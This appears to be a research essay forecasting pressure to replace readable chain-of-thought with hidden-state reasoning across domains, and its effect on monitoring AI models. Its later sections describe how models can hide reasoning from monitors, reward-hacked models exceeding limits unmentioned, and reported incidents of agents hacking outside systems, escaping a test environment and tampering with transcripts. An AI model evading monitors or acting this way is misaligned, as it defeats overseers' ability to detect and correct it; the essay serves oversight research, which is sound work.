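Many experimental robots and self-driving cars use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into movements. Some of these models write a description of the scene or a short plan before each movement. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites robot models that chose actions 0.3 to 0.5 times a second when they wrote first, compared with 3 to 4 times a second for the same design without the writing.

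Lu and colleagues then tested whether writing out the reasoning was worth the delay. They trained three versions of each model. The first learned no written reasoning. The second wrote its reasoning and used the text to choose a movement. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but the part of the model that chooses movements had no access to the text, so it didn't have to wait for it.

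| Version | Robot arm: success | Robot arm: delay | Driving: score | Driving: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned no reasoning | 67.6% | 147 ms | 46.4% | 127 ms |
| Writes, then acts | 73.5% | 495 ms | 52.3% | 269 ms |
| TacitVLA | 72.9% | 147 ms | 52.5% | 127 ms |

Learning to write the reasoning improved both tasks, but reading it before acting added almost nothing. This is probably because the model writes the text from images and instructions it already has, so the text gives it more computation but no new information, and these tasks didn't need the extra computation.

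Text was still useful as memory. In one test, a robot had to press a button a set number of times, and the camera image didn't show how many presses it had made. Models that kept a written list of completed steps succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the version without a list. TacitVLA wrote each entry while the robot was moving, which caused no delay because writing took at most 120 milliseconds and each movement lasted at least 7 seconds.

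In driving, delay is also a safety problem. Writing out the reasoning took an extra 142 milliseconds in Lu and colleagues' test, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 2 metres in that time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving cars, warns that longer reasoning can be dangerous if it delays action. It also describes designs in which a fast system handles routine driving and a slower one reasons about hard cases, such as ambiguous junctions.

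Other researchers have replaced the text with hidden states. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) trains a robot model on written reasoning, then has it reason in hidden states when it acts. *LaST₀* (2026) argues that some physical properties are hard to express in language, and reports a hidden-state robot model that runs 15.4 times a second on one consumer graphics card. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) compresses a model's written reasoning into a few hidden tokens designed so that a model can still put them into words.

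The evidence that hidden states make better driving decisions than text is less clear. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that proposes a second of driving, predicts in hidden states where nearby vehicles will be, and repeats this before choosing a path. Its paths were 1.626 metres from a human driver's on average, compared with 1.650 for a model that reasoned in text. The hidden-state model had slightly fewer collisions within five seconds but left the road slightly more often.

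In Tan and colleagues' own figures, the text model had the smaller error in 9 of 15 types of scenario, although they write that their hidden-state model did better in all of them. When another car cut in, for example, the text model's error was 1.88 metres and the hidden-state model's was 2.39. The text model also had over 100 times as much training data. That makes the hidden-state model's overall result more impressive, but it means we can't tell from the scenario results which medium is better for which situation.

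*LaST-VLA* (2026) cites two driving studies in which written reasoning made plans worse in some scenarios. It also found that hidden-state reasoning made plans worse unless training tied the hidden states to the geometry and movement of the scene.

Engineers can also keep the text and speed it up. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the delay of Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that reasons in text, from 717 to 151 milliseconds with little change in accuracy. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, made the reasoning step of an Alpamayo model about four times faster. Most of the reasoning text was a routine continuation of what the car was already doing, so a faster model could draft it. These methods weaken the case for dropping text but don't remove it, because much of the engineering would also speed up a model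 that writes nothing.

### One score worked through

The pressure formula from the start adds together the value of any accuracy gained by dropping readable reasoning, the tokens saved and the delay avoided. Lu and colleagues' measurements give some of these values for a robot arm. If the arm plans each 250-millisecond movement during the previous one, a plan made without text is ready in time, but reasoning in text makes the arm stand still for 245 milliseconds before every movement.

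| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time the arm stands still per movement | 245 ms | From measured times |
| Extra computing time per movement | 348 ms | From measured times |
| Change in success without the text | −0.6 points | Measured |
| Movements needed for 1,000 tasks | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of robot time | $10 an hour | Assumed |
| Cost of computing time | $2.50 an hour | Assumed |
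| Value of one point of success per 1,000 tasks | $5 | Assumed |

Over 1,000 tasks, the arm would stand still for 6.8 hours, which costs $68. The extra computing takes 9.7 hours and costs $24. The small loss of accuracy from dropping the text costs $3. The pressure is therefore

$P = -3 + 24 + 68 = \$89$

or about 9 cents a task. Accuracy slightly favours the text, and the pressure comes entirely from time. The success rates may also flatter the text if the simulated world pauses while the model thinks, since a real object could roll away.

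Most domains lack measurements like these, so comparing them needs a rougher method. Each domain gets a score from 0 to 5 for the accuracy lost by using words ($L$), the evidence for that loss ($E$), the readiness of an alternative ($R$), the savings in time and tokens ($S$), and commercial weight ($W$). The pressure per task, $p$, and the total, $T$, are

$p = \dfrac{R}{5}\left(\dfrac{E}{5}\,L + S\right), \qquad T = \dfrac{W}{5}\,p$

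Both have a maximum of 10. Weak evidence shrinks the loss, and an alternative that barely works shrinks everything.

Robot control and driving get 5 for savings because delay matters so much. The loss is 1, since accuracy was about equal in the best test but acting late could cause failures that the test didn't count. Evidence and readiness both get 4, because the methods work but mostly in simulation. Commercial weight gets 2, on the assumption that robots and cars of this kind earn much less than general-purpose models do. So

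$p = 0.8\,(0.8 \times 1 + 5) = 4.64, \qquad T = 0.4 \times 4.64 = 1.86$

### The ranking

| Domain | Loss | Evidence | Readiness | Savings | Commercial weight | Per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics and code | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Robot control and driving | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Screen use and 3D design | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Perceptual recognition | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
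| Implicit pattern learning | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Spatial planning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Insight problems | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Mathematics and code come first because of volume. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning on a problem, at $10 per million tokens. Cutting the text by a third saves about 7 cents per problem, which is less than the robot saves on a task, but adds up to about $67 million across a billion problems. Kahn reports that many businesses already complain about the cost of the most advanced models.

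Developers don't need a new architecture to make this saving. *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* points out that extra loops may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. The pressure in mathematics and code will therefore probably shorten written reasoning long before eliminating it. Both domains also matter more than their scores suggest, because the models that write code also answer medical questions and run office software, whereas a robot's control model mostly affects robots.

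The lead over robots is fragile, because a few years of growth could raise the commercial weight of robots and cars from 2 to 3, which would produce a tie.

Screen use comes third, with very little evidence behind it. A model operating software has to look at the screen after each action, and writing out its reasoning before the next one adds delay. Four seconds of writing before each of 60 clicks adds four minutes. Raschka expects developers to spend the coming months or years improving models' use of ordinary software, partly because many programs offer no text commands. But no matched experiment shows that writing between clicks makes a model less accurate. In 3D design, much of the work is also code, which suits text well.

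In perceptual recognition, a model can look at an image and answer without reasoning in words. GPT-4o lost 13 points on matching faces when it reasoned in words, but GPT-5 lost almost nothing on questions about where things were in a picture. The explanation for a single image is also short, so dropping it saves little. Much of the commercial value is in medical images, but the experiments used faces and everyday photographs. Doctors may also want an explanation, which would further reduce the pressure to drop it.

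Per task, implicit pattern learning creates more pressure to move away from reasoning in words than mathematics does. Models often do worse when they try to state a hidden rule, and answering at once is both cheaper and more accurate. But few customers pay for a language model to judge whether strings fit an artificial grammar. If the same loss turned up in a valuable job, such as spotting fraud, this domain would quickly move up the ranking.

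Spatial planning loses the most when reasoning is forced into words, and the paper-folding and cube experiments are fairly well controlled. It still ranks near the bottom of this forecast because drawing takes more compute than writing, and because models' hidden visual tokens have mostly not affected their answers. Developers can get the accuracy by letting the model draw pictures that people can check, so the large loss needn't push them away from readable reasoning.

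Insight problems rank last in this forecast because results from human studies conflict, researchers have mostly tested models on verbal problems where reasoning helped, and there is no proven alternative to reasoning in words.

### Six predictions

1. At the 2027 Conference on Robot Learning, more than half of the papers that train a model on written reasoning will recommend a version that acts without waiting for the text. Probability: 70%. Two people should classify the papers independently, and a third should settle any disagreements.

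2. By the end of 2027, a group outside the developer will publish a no-CoT time horizon of at least 90 minutes in mathematics. Probability: 65%. The central estimate has to reach 90 minutes without relying on invented tests that the model is assumed to fail.

3. By the end of 2027, Anthropic or Google will confirm that one of its released general-purpose models runs some layers more than once per token. Probability: 30%. A technical document or a public statement from a named employee would settle it.

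4. By the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will release a general-purpose model that feeds hidden states back as input for at least 100 consecutive steps. Probability: 12%, rising to 35% by the end of 2029. The company's own description of the architecture would settle it, and looping within a single token would not count.

5. By the end of 2028, someone will publish a test in which a model operating software finishes in half the time when it writes nothing between actions, and loses no more than two points of success. Probability: 50%. The test should use the same model in both conditions and at least 300 tasks.

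6. If someone runs the paired training experiment on legibility rewards by the end of 2028, the loss will be at least five points larger on spatial problems than on step-by-step ones. Probability: 55%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference should also exclude zero.

The 30% for looping is low partly because companies keep their architectures secret and could adopt the method without confirming it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* guesses that GPT-6 Astra uses three or four loops, and notes that published models have used fewer loops as they have grown. A model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops in training, while the largest, with 20 billion, used two. However, the smaller model could run 64 loops after training, so a developer might be able to add loops to a finished model quite easily.

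Passing hidden states from token to token is a bigger change. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives several reasons why companies may hold back. Training would be slower, as it was for Coconut. Nearly all of the companies' training data is written in natural language, so they have no ready supply of hidden-state reasoning to train on. Readable reasoning also has business value, because customers use it to fix their prompts and developers use it to detect misuse.

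On the other side, the post argues that companies now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, where models with hidden-state feedback are at less of a disadvantage. It also argues that companies probably wouldn't keep readable reasoning for long if the alternative were much more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research programme. That commitment should slow a move away from readable reasoning, but it hasn't been tested against a rival with a large advantage.

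### How other forecasts compare

Several published forecasts give earlier dates for hidden-state reasoning. In Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* (2025), the central estimate from 49 forecasters was 1 December 2027. An earlier version, with 13 forecasters, had a median of June 2027 and the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and September 2028.

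Traders on the Manifold market *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* put the probability at 38% by the start of 2027, 54% by the start of 2028 and 87% by the start of 2030. Traders on another Manifold market, about when the leading model will reason in hidden states, gave similar odds for the first two dates. Manifold uses play money and these markets had few traders, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

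In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a leading company adopts hidden-state reasoning in March 2027. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the original 23 months would stretch to a date between May and December 2027. This assumes that the adoption of hidden-state reasoning keeps pace with the scenario's other events.

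*My AI Predictions for 2027* instead expects language models to keep reasoning in text. It also predicts that their progress will have visibly levelled off by then, which looks much less likely after GPT-6 Astra. Models could still keep reasoning in text for other reasons, such as the cost of training the alternative. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and found that they disagreed about whether hidden-state designs would become dominant.

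A probability of 12% by the end of 2027 is far below the markets' figures, partly because the definitions differ. Manifold's *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?* would count a looped design if it were among the best models. GPT-6 Astra still writes much of its reasoning in text but might satisfy such a question, so the question could resolve yes without a large loss of readable reasoning.

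Another Manifold market stood at 70% on whether a leading model will think in something other than human language by the end of 2030. The market is about whether people can follow the model's thinking, but a mixture of text, images and video might count, and that could include drawings an overseer can read.

Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, which stood at 47%, sets a much stricter limit. Under that limit, a system stops relying on text only when it can perform more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing information through text. By the market's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model would need about 250 such passes in a row. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests a limit of 10,000 instead.

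These limits depend on what counts as one operation. The deepest open model in that post performs about 470 operations per pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count smaller operations, and their upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. By their method, an ordinary model that reasons in text could already exceed the 10,000 limit, so a forecast about serial depth needs to specify the counting method as well as the number.

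### What would change the order

Faster written reasoning could lower the ranking of robots and cars. If it fit within the time between movements, their savings score might fall from 5 to 2, and their total from 1.9 to 0.9. Tests on real roads could have the same effect if cars that write out their reasoning before acting avoided more accidents, especially in situations like the cut-ins where Tan and colleagues' text model did better. The survey also describes hidden-state reasoning as hard to certify, so regulators might require readable reasoning even if it were slower.

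Cheap tokens would weaken the case for mathematics and code. If their savings score fell from 4 to 2, their total would drop to about 1.6, behind robots and cars. Longer reasoning would strengthen it, because a model that works on a proof for a week has far more text to cut than one that answers in a minute.

Spatial planning would rank higher if hidden visual tokens began to carry useful information and use less compute than text. Raising its readiness score to 4 and its savings score to 2 would tie it with screen use. It would rank higher still if requiring drawings to be readable removed most of the accuracy gained from drawing.

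Insight problems would rank last even if studies found a large, well-replicated loss. Their total would stay below 0.2, because there is still no good alternative and their commercial weight is low. But that weight could be wrong. If companies come to value original discoveries above routine work, and hidden states prove better for finding them, insight could become one of the most important domains.

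One experiment could move perceptual recognition further than any other domain. Researchers would need to train one model to answer medical-image questions immediately and a matched copy to reason in words first, then test both on new patients. If the model that reasons in words consistently did much worse, the domain's loss and evidence scores would rise to 4 and its total to 2.0, just ahead of robots and cars.

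## What the pressure means for overseeing models

Most of the tasks that suffer when a model reasons in words are ones where overseers have less need to read its reasoning. For example, an overseer loses little when a robot moves its arm without writing first. Programming is the important exception, because developers have strong reasons to cut the written reasoning there and models have already done harm with code. Developers also build general-purpose models, so a change they make for one domain may alter how a model reasons in every domain.

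### When a model has to write its plan down

Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring chains of thought has three premises. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, because results from later layers have no other way back to the earlier ones. Since models learn to write from human language, people can usually understand that text. If all three premises hold, a model can't work out such a plan without writing some of it where a monitor can read it.

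On easier tasks, a model could manage without writing out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway. Monitors can catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading it. But the tendency could disappear if training penalises long reasoning, or if a model learns that someone is reading. According to Korbak and colleagues, it is unclear how much of monitors' success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their tendency to do so.

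A model's need to reason in words may guarantee very little text. Suppose a plan takes 40 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do eight steps in each pass through its layers. It needs five passes and writes one token per pass, so it has to write at least four tokens before the final one. If it could do 16 steps per pass, it would need only two tokens before the final one. Real plans usually require carrying more information between passes than a single token can hold, so the true minimum is higher, but it is probably still far below the thousands of words that reasoning models write. Much of the text that monitors read may therefore be there only because models tend to write it.

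The text a model needs to write to work through a task might also look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in its hidden states. Some dangerous actions take hardly any reasoning. As no-CoT time horizons lengthen, models will need to write down fewer of their plans, though a horizon measured on competition mathematics may not carry over to planning an attack.

### Where harmful plans form

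Planning is largely verbal. A plan to sabotage a project is a series of steps with conditions attached, and the human experiments suggest that putting such steps into words does little harm to performance. Developers would therefore gain little accuracy by moving this kind of reasoning out of text, though they might still save tokens and time.

Perception and control tasks are under more pressure, but the harm there usually comes from mistakes, such as a car misjudging a gap, rather than from a plan that an overseer could discover. Written reasoning also may not explain the action. In TacitVLA, for example, the part that chooses movements never receives the text.

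Persuasion is verbal too, but a model may not need to reason in writing before it produces a fluent, misleading message. GPT-6 Astra already answers nearly all questions about false beliefs without writing any reasoning. An overseer can read the message, but the intention behind it might never appear in the chain of thought. A long campaign of manipulation would take more planning and so leave the overseer more to read.

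The pressure is strong in programming, which shares first place with mathematics in the forecast, and so is the danger. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from this year, all of which involved code. Agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers, and Google's Gemini escaped a testing environment and hacked several companies.

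In the Hugging Face case, the agents did at least some of their planning in words. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the case using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but the investigators still had plenty to read. OpenAI's own judgement is that its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

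Developers can lose some of this evidence even if their models keep reasoning in text. Guan and colleagues found that shorter chains of thought are typically harder to monitor, so a developer who shortens reasoning to make programming cheaper may weaken oversight in the domain where overseers have most recently needed it.

### Spillover from one domain to another

A general-purpose model uses the same layers to plan a route, write code and answer a legal question. If a developer adds loops to save tokens in mathematics, the model can use the extra computation for any other task, including planning how to get around a safeguard. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites work by Hadida and colleagues showing that models can also carry obfuscated reasoning learned in training over to tasks they never trained on.

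Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra loops make a chain of thought less informative. They used Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance that normally loop through their layers four times per token, and compared the same model at four, six and eight loops.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought showed the model relying on this hint. The score allows for answers that the model would have got right anyway:

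$R = \dfrac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no hint})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hint})}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(\dfrac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint, right})}{R},\ 1\right)$

Suppose the hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%. At least half of the right answers then depend on it, so $R$ is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30% of the right answers, the score is 60%.

On three tasks, more loops lowered the score when the prompt told the model to hide the hint. These are the results for the smaller Ouro model:

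| Task | Four runs | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores stayed fairly stable on questions about health, safety, general knowledge, preferences and legal judgements. They fell on the technical tasks, which are more like hacking than legal questions are.

With extra loops, the model mentioned the hint less, but its text was not consistently shorter, and changes in accuracy did not explain the lower scores. In one logic puzzle, its reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times with four runs, 6 times with six and never with eight. Extra loops may help a model control what it writes without removing its need to write, but the experiment can't separate better control from a reduced need to write.

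The logic task had only 50 questions, and a model trained to run its layers eight times might behave differently from Ouro, whose default is four. The researchers also left out programming and agent tasks, which were too hard for the open looped models available. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the long plans that worry overseers most.

Looping doesn't make every model hard to monitor. Wang and colleagues also tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. When told to hide the hint, it averaged 78.8% over the eight tasks, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. But the models differ in training data, and two passes through the layers is not much looping. Wang and colleagues cite a September study by Kuhn and colleagues that found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

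### A general decline, and one of its causes

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although 凤凰网科技 reports that they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The AISI report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests where the monitor saw only a model's actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones did.

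AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. The decline matters because developers already depend on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. AISI's findings concern whole models, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from architecture or from pressure in any one domain.

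Badly specified rewards can make a model's reasoning hard to monitor even when its architecture stays the same. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, they compared two answers that people liked equally and were rewarded for favouring the one from Gemini. In the third, they were rewarded for code that passed some tests and failed others.

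The models learned to produce the rewarded behavior in at least 59% of programming attempts and 93% of attempts on the other tasks. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, for example, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times that many words. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, so the model could do it without mentioning it in its reasoning, which mostly followed the prompt.

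Training is more likely to give wrong rewards where results are hard to check, as in graphic design or office work on a screen. Models could therefore become harder to monitor in these domains even if they keep reasoning in text.

The paper's partial remedy is a second training run. Another model infers from past attempts what the reward actually favours, and the prompt includes this description in half of the new attempts. The model being trained then learns to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The monitor caught 85% of cases instead of 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. The behaviour itself fell only slightly, from 87% of attempts to 79% on average.

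### Responses by domain

| Response | Where it fits best | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require text at decision points | Robots, cars and screen use | Delay at those points | The model may already have decided |
| Require drawings or code that people can check | Spatial planning and 3D design | More computing power | The model may not follow what it drew |
| Read hidden states | Perception and hidden-state reasoning | Research, and access to the model's internals | Methods struggle with long, complex tasks |
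| Use separate models | Robots and cars | Building and maintaining two systems | Of little help in mathematics and code |
| Publish measurements of monitorability | General-purpose models | Staff time and some trade secrets | Developers can publish poor scores and release the model anyway |

Requiring text only at decision points can add little delay. In the robot example from the forecast, writing before only one movement in 50 would cut the arm's idle time over 1,000 tasks from 6.8 hours to about eight minutes. For an agent that operates software, the obvious points are just before it deletes files, spends money or changes who has access to something. But engineers have to choose these points in advance, and they could leave out an important one.

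The text might also justify a decision that the model has already made. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes tests that alter the written reasoning and check whether the model then does worse. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying much on the text. Overseers can also question the model afterwards, which uses extra tokens only when someone asks. Guan and colleagues report that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions.

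Drawings take more resources than a typed grid or a short program, so an overseer should prefer one of those when it can hold the same information. For paper folding, drawings may be the only readable record that doesn't reduce accuracy much.

Reading hidden states would help most where there is no written reasoning. It can work when researchers know what to look for, such as a character's position in a maze. Finding an unknown intention in a task that lasts for days is much harder. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't mention these techniques, and its investigators couldn't run the main model involved. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's safety report,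 OpenAI has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring yet but is investing in other methods.

Using separate models would limit spillover. In driving designs that pair a fast system with a slower one, only the fast one would need to do without readable reasoning. The developer would have to make sure the two communicate in a form people can read. Separation wouldn't work well for programming, because the model that writes the code is also the one that could plan to misuse it.

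Published measurements would let outsiders see whether any of this is working. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability scores and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if its scores fall during training. They also warn against an absolute promise to preserve monitorability, since a training method that made models much safer might justify a small loss.

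Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers also report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures. This would reveal some intellectual property about their architectures. The measure is also incomplete, because agents could pass each other stored hidden states with only a small increase in depth.

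Davies and Bearman propose five things to disclose:

- outside access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects how the model reached its answer
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one item, but that every item has been reported by at least one of the three. The main drawback comes from sharing raw reasoning, which rivals could use to train their own models and which sometimes contains dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would give only qualified outsiders access to it. They also acknowledge that publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway.

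These figures would be more useful if developers published them separately for each kind of task. If the smaller Ouro model's scores had not changed on the other five tasks, its average over all eight would have fallen by only 8 points, even though its logic score fell by 36.
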